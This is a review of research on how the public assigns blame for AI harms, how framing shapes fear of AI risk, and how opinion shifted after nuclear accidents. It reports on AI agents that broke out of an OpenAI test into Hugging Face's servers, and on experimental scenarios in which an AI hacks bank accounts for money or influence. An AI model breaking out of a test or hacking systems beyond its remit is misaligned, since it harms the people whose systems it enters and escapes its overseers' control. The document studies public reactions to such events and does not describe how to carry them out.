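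A follow-up study with 299 participants attributed the same errors in unemployment benefits to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). This suggests that people who hear that "an AI" broke into Hugging Face will draw broader conclusions than people who hear that OpenAI did. But participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's decisions, and few people would assume that about the July attack.

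The main weakness of these studies is that no group read about a service that worked properly. They show that people expect more failures from the next algorithm than from the next person, but not how much the first failure changed their minds, because participants may have distrusted algorithms all along. Several of the studies reduced this problem by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong anyway. Manoli and colleagues dealt with it better by including a neutral version.

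It is not clear why Manoli and colleagues' first experiment found no significant difference between AIs and humans. They suggest the reason is that human assistants are a narrow group whose members seem alike. But officials who calculate benefits are also a narrow group, and a difference did appear between them and AIs. Perhaps people generalise differently from sabotage than from a miscalculation. Or perhaps the first experiment missed a real difference, as its results did point in the same direction.

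Longoni and colleagues describe people as overgeneralising. That description is fair when state governments buy unrelated software. It would be less fair for AI agents that are copies of one model, because someone who hears that a model misbehaved at one company has good reason to worry about the same model at another.

### The AI, its maker, its user or its victim

People who hold a human responsible for an incident have less reason to think worse of AI. Experiments on blame have produced conflicting results about how often people hold a human responsible.

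Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. Either heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered, or a drought made many people ill.

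For all three versions of Jarvis, whether it had known about the pollution mattered most. Participants were about as willing to say the robot knew as to say the employee did. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knowingly polluted the water less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

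Their favoured explanation is that when the harm is real, people look for a human who is actually responsible. They also suggest that people use blame to change behaviour or warn others, and that both work better on humans. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.047), and each of the 12 versions had only about 43 readers, so the finding needs replication.

In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) ran an experiment on car accidents with 284 participants, varying whether the driver was a human or an AI and whether the victim survived. They reported that participants blamed the AI driver more than the human one, and blamed drivers more when the victim died.

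Results also conflict for cars in which a human and an automated system share control. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* summarises a study in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes one in which people blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. The institute suggests that the public does not yet see such a car as acting and deciding freely.

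#### AI agents that hack a bank

The five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) are the closest match to the July incident. British and American participants read that an AI had hacked into bank accounts and stolen money, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on several scales, including blame.

In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

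| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The method: the user asked only for money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

So people blame an AI more when it chooses the harmful method itself, but still less than they blame a human who does the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the bank, blame for the hacker rose to 94.

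They then added a developer, who had either found the danger in testing and released the AI anyway, or had never run the tests. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the theft, to a similar degree in both cases. When the AI had chosen the method, adding the developer sharply reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Splitting the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out also reduced blame for the user, from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different.

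#### Blame that moves to the victim

Courts cannot hold an AI liable, so someone else has to bear any share of fault assigned to it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which criminals used an AI to clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos. After some training in how the law defines fault, participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI.

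About 36% of them gave the AI a share of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Between 27% and 73% of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Under some American rules, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, so a juror's anger at an AI could help the company that ran it.

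People do not always excuse companies, though. Manoli and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them, partly because the robots seemed to have little control. Nguyen and colleagues describe work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. So someone who blames the AI can still want its developer to pay.

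### Why the results conflict

Some of these conflicts disappear when it is clear whom the AI is being compared with. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI more than the user who gave it an innocent request, but less than a human who made the same choice as the AI. A headline could therefore say that people blame AI more than humans, or less, depending on which comparison it used.

| Experiment | Comparison | Who got more blame |
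|---|---|---|
| Stuart and Kneer | A robot with a person or company in the same job, after people fell ill | The person or company |
| Hong and colleagues | An AI driver with a human driver | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado, basic story | An AI that chose to hack with the user who asked for money | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado, roles reversed | A human who chose to hack with an AI that chose to hack | The human |

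This does not explain why Hong and colleagues disagree with Stuart and Kneer, since both compared an AI with a human in the same role. The effect of the harm's severity may depend on whether a human is available to blame. Hong and colleagues asked participants to judge only the driver, so participants angry about a death could not blame anyone else. The robot Jarvis worked for a farming company, which readers could obviously blame instead. If this is right, worse harm should increase blame for an AI that acts alone and reduce it for an AI with a careless owner. Researchers could test this by varying both factors in the same story.

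People also blame an AI less when it seems to be carrying out orders, which may be why an automated car with a human at the wheel gets less blame in some studies. But participants may imagine very different amounts of control when a story mentions only a "robot" or "AI". Stuart and Kneer worried that their participants had imagined something humanlike and futuristic. Their study and the one on car accidents also predate ChatGPT, so the participants had less experience of AI than most people have now.

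The form of the question can also force a trade-off between blaming the AI and blaming others. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to divide 100% of the fault, so any blame for the AI left less for everyone else. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame both the AI and the developer heavily. A poll that asks who was "most" to blame for an incident may make people look more divided than they are.

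In the Hugging Face incident, humans set an acceptable goal and the agents chose the harmful method, and OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people will hold both the agents and the company responsible, and that evidence of OpenAI's carelessness will do little to reduce how much they blame the AI. An accusation of negligence, such as California's, may therefore leave people as worried about AI as before.

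### From current AI to AGI

None of these experiments measured beliefs about AGI. Manoli and colleagues' phrase "AIs, in general" could include AGI, but they did not ask participants how they understood it. Most participants were probably thinking of the chatbots they use, and someone can decide that chatbots are untrustworthy without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

In Carro and Lagnado's third version of the bank story, the AI works out that money would give it more influence over society and hacks the accounts for that reason. People who worry about AGI-level risk expect this kind of power-seeking. Yet participants blamed this AI no more than one that hacked the bank because a user wanted money. They may still have found one more alarming than the other, because the researchers asked only about the theft, and fear of AGI concerns what a later AI might do.

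Spillover to other current systems could accompany either more or less worry about AGI, depending on whether the incident looked like incompetence or intent. An algorithm that cannot calculate Tammy Dobbs's care hours may not seem capable of threatening civilisation, and people may expect better AI to make fewer mistakes. They could then trust today's AI less and also worry less about AGI. After deliberate sabotage, people may instead expect better AI to be better at sabotage.

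### An experiment on the missing step

A researcher could extend Manoli and colleagues' design to test this. At least a week beforehand, participants would answer questions about AI mixed with questions on other subjects, so that the purpose was not obvious. They would then read one of four reports, chosen at random:

1. AI agents deliberately break into a company's servers to pass a test.
2. AI agents do the same damage to the servers by mistake.
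3. Human contractors deliberately break in to pass a test.
4. AI agents take the test and nothing goes wrong.

Afterwards, participants would estimate how likely a similar incident is with the same model, other companies' current models, models five years from now, and AGI, which the survey would define. They would also estimate the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe this century. Their answers would show how far the spillover extends. Separate questions would cover interest in the story, worry about AI and support for particular policies.

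Questions about current models might prompt participants to generalise from them, so half should get the questions about AGI first. All participants should also estimate the chance of nuclear war. If those estimates rise too, the story has only made people more pessimistic. If the story about a human break-in raises concern about AGI as much as the one about an AI break-in, people are reacting to hacking and not to AI.

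The researcher should analyse the estimated probabilities of catastrophe as odds and not just average the percentages. An average treats a rise from 50% to 54% the same as a rise from 1% to 5%, although the second is a far bigger proportional change in the odds.

The experiment would have to be large, because beliefs about AGI probably change less than opinions of AIs in general. It would need about 1,570 people for each report to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If people's answers before and after are closely related, the earlier questionnaire could roughly halve that number, for a total of about 3,200 people across all the reports. The researcher should repeat the questions a month later, since a brief effect would not matter much to politics.

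The hardest choice is whether to invent the reports. With invented reports, the researcher can change one detail and keep the rest the same, but a participant who knows that the story is fictional has no reason to change a belief about the real world. Real incidents avoid this problem, but no human break-in will match an AI one in every detail, and many participants will already have an opinion about the famous cases. A reasonable compromise is to use a real AI incident that got little coverage, compare it with a real report of an uneventful test, and use invented stories only for the comparison with humans. To study framing, the researcher could also vary whether a report presents the incident as a single case or as part of a pattern.

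## Experiments on how AI risk is framed

In the 1980s, the American political scientist Shanto Iyengar used television news to study how episodic reports, which present one event or person, differ from thematic reports, which present the wider trend. Coverage of the July break-in is episodic when it follows the agents out of OpenAI's test and into Hugging Face's servers, and thematic when it puts the break-in beside other cases in which companies lost control of AI agents.

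### Single cases and patterns

Iyengar paid local residents to watch television news in which one story differed between groups. In the experiments on poverty, some people saw a "thematic" report on national trends and others saw an "episodic" report on a particular poor person or family. He then asked them to explain in their own words what causes poverty. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he reported that the thematic story led people to name social causes, such as the economy or government policy, while the episodic stories led more of them to hold the poor responsible. Most television coverage of poverty, crime and terrorism was episodic, and he thought this protected politicians from blame.

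The result did not hold for every issue. Viewers mostly blamed unemployment on the economy and the government whichever kind of story they saw.

Iyengar's findings suggest that thematic coverage of AI would lead readers to assign less responsibility to OpenAI and more to the industry and its regulators. But an episodic story about the July incident features an AI, a careless company and a victim, so it is hard to say which of them readers would blame. Iyengar's experiments also measured how people assigned responsibility and did not measure fear.

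The two kinds of report also contain different facts. A reader who learns of many cases has more evidence than a reader who hears of one. To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same facts and change only the emphasis.

Kimberly Gross (2008), in *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, tested whether a personal story or a general argument is more persuasive. She had people read a newspaper column against mandatory minimum prison sentences. One version told the story of a woman serving such a sentence, and another made the argument in general terms. The story aroused more emotion, but the general argument changed more opinions.

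Research on charity seemed to show that people give more in response to one person's story than to statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about 1,000 people in 2023, they did not find that people gave more to the single child.

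*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, may explain some of this disagreement. Statistics were more persuasive on average, but anecdotes were more persuasive when people felt emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe or concerned their own health. If this applies to AI, a parent whose child confides in a chatbot may respond more to one family's story than to statistics. The July break-in involved servers most people had never heard of, so statistics about such incidents might persuade them more than an account of that one.

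### Metaphors

In Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky's 2011 paper *Metaphors We Think With*, people read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. Readers of the beast version were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to propose more police and harsher punishment, and few of them thought the metaphor had influenced them.

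Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to confirm this in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version without any metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. The metaphor made no difference. People moved towards law enforcement after reading any version of the text about crime. The original design could not have revealed this because it had no neutral version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. Metaphors may therefore sometimes change opinions about policy, but the most famous demonstration is not reliable enough to support a communications strategy.

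#### Metaphors for AI bias

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that researches how to talk about social issues, has run some of the largest tests of metaphors for AI. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. One message compared AI to an amplifier that makes society's existing biases louder. Another described it as shredding data and taping the pieces back together, which distorts the original. Participants had to look at a message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions on topics including AI bias and policy.

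The control group read nothing, which Steen's experiments showed is a serious weakness. Any effect could come from reading that AI can be biased rather than from the amplifier metaphor. A fair test would give the control group the same explanation in literal words. The first survey also compared six messages on roughly seven outcomes. Even if no message had any effect, around two of these roughly 42 comparisons would reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

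The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and the first began months before ChatGPT was released. They also dealt with bias, which is very different from loss of control. People don't expect an amplifier, which makes an existing problem bigger, to pursue a goal of its own.

#### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics often object to describing AI with words such as "think" and "decide", because such words may make people expect too much of it or fear it for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on American adults between January and May 2026 (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). In the main comparison, 718 people read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products.

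Half of the participants read descriptions of AI in humanlike terms, and half read edited versions with the same content. For example, one humanlike passage described how nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the edited version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about five subjects: responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society.

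Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can fail to find an effect, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is hardly any effect. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

For language models alone, the results on loss of control were inconclusive, and that is the combination most relevant here. The experiment also cannot detect the effect of reading "the AI decided" every day for years. But it gives editors some reason to worry less about verbs like "decided". Accounts of the July incident that focus on the agents differ from those that focus on OpenAI in both wording and choice of facts, and the choice of facts probably matters more.

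Results from a fifth group, of 97 people, support this. They read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, in a packet the researchers called Doomsday. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37).

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, measured confidence would have fallen even without the articles. Hou and colleagues could check this by comparing the Doomsday readers with people who read the neutral packets. The question about society does not have this problem.

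Readers' belief that humans could lose control of AI did not clearly change, even though the articles were about catastrophe. The study had only 97 readers and asked different questions before and after, so it can't rule out that the articles persuaded some of them. The result is consistent with readers becoming gloomier about AI in general without accepting that particular claim.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

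Some critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

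Each participant in the three main groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, depending on the group. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of risk. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant how likely the problem was to happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how much it would matter if it did. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

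| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
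| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The effect was modest but appeared in two large samples. The same headlines mostly left concern about immediate harm unchanged or raised it slightly.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. This difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the third, larger experiment did not reproduce it. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes somewhat further than the evidence when it concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi conclude more carefully that they found no consistent sign of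 distraction.

Participants in their experiments could also rate every risk highly, because a high rating for one did not limit the rating for another. Critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, which are limited. A senator who holds a hearing on extinction may have to cancel one on deepfakes, even if voters care about both.

#### The reverse comparison

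For AI incidents, which are present harms, the opposite effect matters more. The question is whether news of an incident makes people more worried about AGI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could help answer this because one group read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones.

The article graphs that group's ratings of existential risk but gives no effect size and does not discuss the comparison. The finding that has attracted attention therefore concerns only one direction, and it is not evidence for or against the idea that stories about present harm lead people to worry about extinction. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,200 people in the third experiment, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

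Even then, the answer would apply only loosely to the July incident. The immediate risks Hoes and Gilardi had in mind include bias, misinformation and job losses. People can blame most of these on bad data, bad actors or greedy employers, and none of them requires an AI to act against its developer's instructions. A headline about agents that broke out of a test is more like a story about existential risk, so it might affect fear of AGI more than a headline about biased hiring software would.

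### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners need to know what gets people to act, which is not the same as what frightens them. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They concluded that the best subjects for a campaign about AI were jobs and children, and that the worst was existential risk.

The researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, a campaign agency. They say they want to mobilise the public in favour of stronger AI policy, including policy against catastrophic risks, so their result does not come from people who dismiss the risk of extinction. But they were looking for campaign material, and they already had psychological arguments for expecting warnings about extinction to fail.

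The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating everything as very important.

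"Weakest" therefore means that the messages about existential risk did worst against the other 15. This ranking does not show that they had no effect or put people off, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded someone to sign a petition. The survey also did not measure whether people believed the messages. Someone could think that extinction is quite likely and still choose the message about jobs, because a petition seems more likely to save a job than to prevent extinction.

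The ranking also varied more across groups than the researchers' summaries suggest. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' online summary of the study, calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", as does the paper's abstract.

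Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, in which a speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been around zero, the middle of the scale. One badly written message about extinction could perhaps lower that theme's average in the same way. The therapist message also told a single person's story, so its poor result is a little more evidence that personal stories don't always work best.

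Although few Americans have experienced an attack with weapons of mass destruction, messages about such weapons did moderately well, especially among the oldest respondents and people who had voted for Donald Trump. This suggests that people do not reject every message about mass death, and that naming a familiar cause may help. A message that explained how AI agents might gain control of particular systems could do better than one that only predicted extinction, but the survey did not isolate that difference.

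The researchers explain the poor result for extinction partly with terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Simpler explanations are that people think extinction is improbable or far away, or that nothing they sign will affect it.

#### Searches after real news

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They hardly changed around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more, after news coverage of the deaths of a Belgian man in 2023, a Florida teenager in 2024 and a Californian teenager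 in 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Californian case.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025, though by less. The researchers dismiss this rise as a by-product of the interest in suicide, but such a by-product would suggest that a present harm can make people think about AGI-level risk. One rise is very weak evidence, since other AI news from the same weeks could have caused it, and people may search for a phrase because they find it ridiculous. Checking whether searches for extinction also rose after other harmful incidents would help test the link.

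### A long argument in front of an audience

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 for their views before and after hearing the full case for AGI-level risk. Soares, who is sceptical about warning shots, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

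The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. For someone at the average, this is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

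Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median can therefore jump by 20 points when only a few people move to an adjacent range, so the average is a better measure of the change.

Newcomers changed most:

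| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is very weak evidence. The pattern among the others makes sense, because people learn less from an argument they have already heard. It also suggests that a campaign would have less effect as its argument became better known.

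The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answers he would like, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker also co-wrote both the book and the study. The figures describe changes in one sympathetic audience within about an hour.

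### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in how much people read or heard, what the researchers compared it with, and what they counted as a response.

| Study | What people saw or heard | Comparison | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with short introductions | People who saw none, assigned at random | Ratings of AI's risks |
| Hou and colleagues, wording | Seven or eight pages of neutral explanation | The same content in other words, assigned at random | Opinions on five subjects |
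| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday | Articles about catastrophe | The same people beforehand | Opinions on five subjects |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, survey | Four short messages at a time | The other messages | Which message was most compelling |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, searches | Real news | Other periods | Google searches |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour of argument and questions | The same people beforehand | Estimated probability of catastrophe |

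These results do not show whether a long argument is more or less effective than a headline, because the effects were measured in different units (a quarter of a point on a rating scale and six percentage points of probability) and in different groups of people. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people from one population to read headlines, watch the Harvard event or watch a lecture on something else, and then asking all of them the same questions.

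Experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's are best at identifying a cause, because participants are randomly assigned what to read. But they make people read things that many would have skipped, and they measure the response almost immediately. Outside experiments, people choose their news and usually hear other people's opinions of it too. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing frames can cancel each other out when people hear both, and that a strong argument tends to be more persuasive than a weak one even if people hear the weak one more often. After July, anyone who followed the news could hear both that the agents were out of control and that OpenAI had run a careless test. An experiment that presents only one of these frames will probably exaggerate its effect on the public.

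### Framing choices with evidence and without it

The best-supported way for campaigners to raise concern about existential risk is to tell people about it. Both experiments by Hoes and Gilardi that measured this concern on the five-point scale found an effect. Their work is also fairly good evidence that stories about existential risk will not make people care less about present harms. Whether the added concern lasts for even a month is unknown.

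Emphasizing a particular harm can affect support for policy without any mention of AGI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The negative information increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, so campaigners may gain less than they expect from a distinguished spokesperson.

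Campaigners who want signatures have some reason to start with jobs or children, though the evidence is one survey of what people say would move them. The next step in Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is less certain. They hope public anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits and testing requirements, which could then help against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, since separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one movement. They also admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about agents that escape from a test.

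Advice on metaphors has less evidence behind it. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, recommends saying that AI echoes and amplifies what is already in society, presenting bias as systemic and not as a glitch, and showing the role of humans at every stage. Presenting bias as systemic is close to using a thematic frame, which Iyengar's work gives some support for where responsibility is concerned. But the guide is about bias, and someone who used it to describe the July break-in would emphasise the people at OpenAI more than the agents.

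*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, argues that frames are easier to change while people still disagree about what the technology is. Its participants described AI as an assistant, a "proto-entity" and an "invisible friend". In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected over 12,000 descriptions from Americans, who compared AI to things as different as a tool, a brain and a search engine. Both studies found disagreement, but neither tested whether a new metaphor would change people's estimates of the danger.

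The effect of presenting an AI incident as a single case or as part of a pattern also has to be inferred from studies of other subjects. Studies of poverty, prison sentences and hunger are a poor guide to how readers would react to a break-in by AI agents, and their results conflict. Until someone runs the experiment with a real AI incident, reporters should decide whether to mention earlier cases by whether they help readers judge what happened, because research has not shown how mentioning them affects what readers believe about AGI.

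## Public opinion after accidents with other technologies

Surveys taken around real accidents can show how opinion changes over months and years, which experiments on framing rarely measure. Pollsters have tracked opinion this way most often for nuclear power, after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but also for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

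It is hard to tell how much an accident changes public opinion, because opinion also shifts without one. Common Dreams (2016) reported a Gallup poll in which 54% of Americans opposed nuclear energy, up from 43% a year earlier, even though Fukushima had happened five years before. If a reactor had melted down that winter, almost everyone would have attributed the increase to the meltdown.

### How researchers estimate an accident's effect

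Asking people whether an accident changed their minds is quick but unreliable. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and as many said it had made no difference, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In a Langer Research Associates poll after Fukushima, 42% said they had become less confident in nuclear safety. Support did not fall by anywhere near 42 points either time, and many of these people had probably disliked nuclear power already. The psychologist Bas Verplanken surveyed the same Dutch people before and after Chernobyl and found that how much they said they had changed was only weakly related to how much their answers had changed (*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989)).

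Researchers therefore prefer to compare answers that people gave at the time. They have several ways of doing this:

| Design | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Different people polled before and after | Errors of memory | Differences between the two samples; other events in between |
| The same people surveyed before and after (a panel) | Differences between samples, if few people drop out | Other events in between; an effect of the first questionnaire on later answers |
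| One survey that an event interrupts | Most slow trends and most events outside a few weeks | Differences between people who answer early and late; other events in the same days |
| Change near the event compared with change far away | Anything that would have affected both groups equally | Effects that the accident had on everyone |

When polls are years apart, an accident can appear to have caused a change in opinion that came before it. Gallup found that opposition to having a nuclear plant nearby rose sharply between 1976 and 1986, and connected this with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But a Harris poll in October 1978, before either accident, had already found 56% of Americans against a local plant and 35% in favour. The change had largely happened before the accidents, which the 1976 and 1986 polls alone could not show.

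If an unexpected event happens during a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after, which avoids a long gap between the two sets of interviews. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* that this comparison is fair only if the date of a person's interview is unrelated to the opinions they would have given had the event not happened. That condition often fails, because interviewers may finish one region before they start the next. Politicians and journalists also respond to an accident within days, so the method measures the combined effect of the accident and their response.

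Jan Goebel and colleagues used household surveys already under way in Germany, Switzerland and Britain when the Fukushima accident began. In their 2015 paper, they reported that Germans became more worried about the environment, but that life satisfaction did not fall significantly in any of the three countries.

Results like this need more caution than their p-values suggest. In *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, Frese (2026) ran tens of millions of placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, checking for effects where none should exist. The usual methods found a significant effect at more than twice the intended 5% rate.

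Suppose support for a technology falls by 12 points in towns near an accident and by 7 points elsewhere. The 5-point difference is the extra effect of living nearby, provided that opinion in both places would have changed equally without the accident. But if people elsewhere changed their minds because they watched the accident on television, the accident also caused some or all of the 7-point fall, and the 5-point difference excludes that effect.

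### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the following nine months. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who did not by 26 percentage points. Their lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards and recovered to 19 points by August, but it fell again in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 it was 12 points, so about half of the loss remained after nine months.

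The dip in the autumn suggests that an investigation can remind people of an accident. The investigators' reports on the Hugging Face break-in, published weeks after the first news of it, could have had the same effect.

Majorities in several polls accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of hiding the danger. Public concern also extended beyond the company. Between 50% and 75% of respondents, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event, and 52% in the Washington area thought a "much worse" accident was at least somewhat likely. Pollsters had no earlier answer to compare with the 52%, so it does not show that the accident made anyone more pessimistic.

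When pollsters repeated a question they had asked before the accident, the share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" had risen by only 2 points between October 1978 and April 1979. Resources suggests that opinion had already begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident, and that people interpreted the accident in line with the views they already held. Supporters of nuclear power could say that the emergency systems had worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a disaster. People disagree about near misses with AI in the same way.

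Poll results could depend more on the wording of the question than on the accident. Opposition to new plants varied by 40 percentage points depending on how strongly the question assured people that the plants would be safe. About 70% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions had been answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Campaigners against the plants and industry lobbyists could therefore each have cited a genuine poll in their favour.

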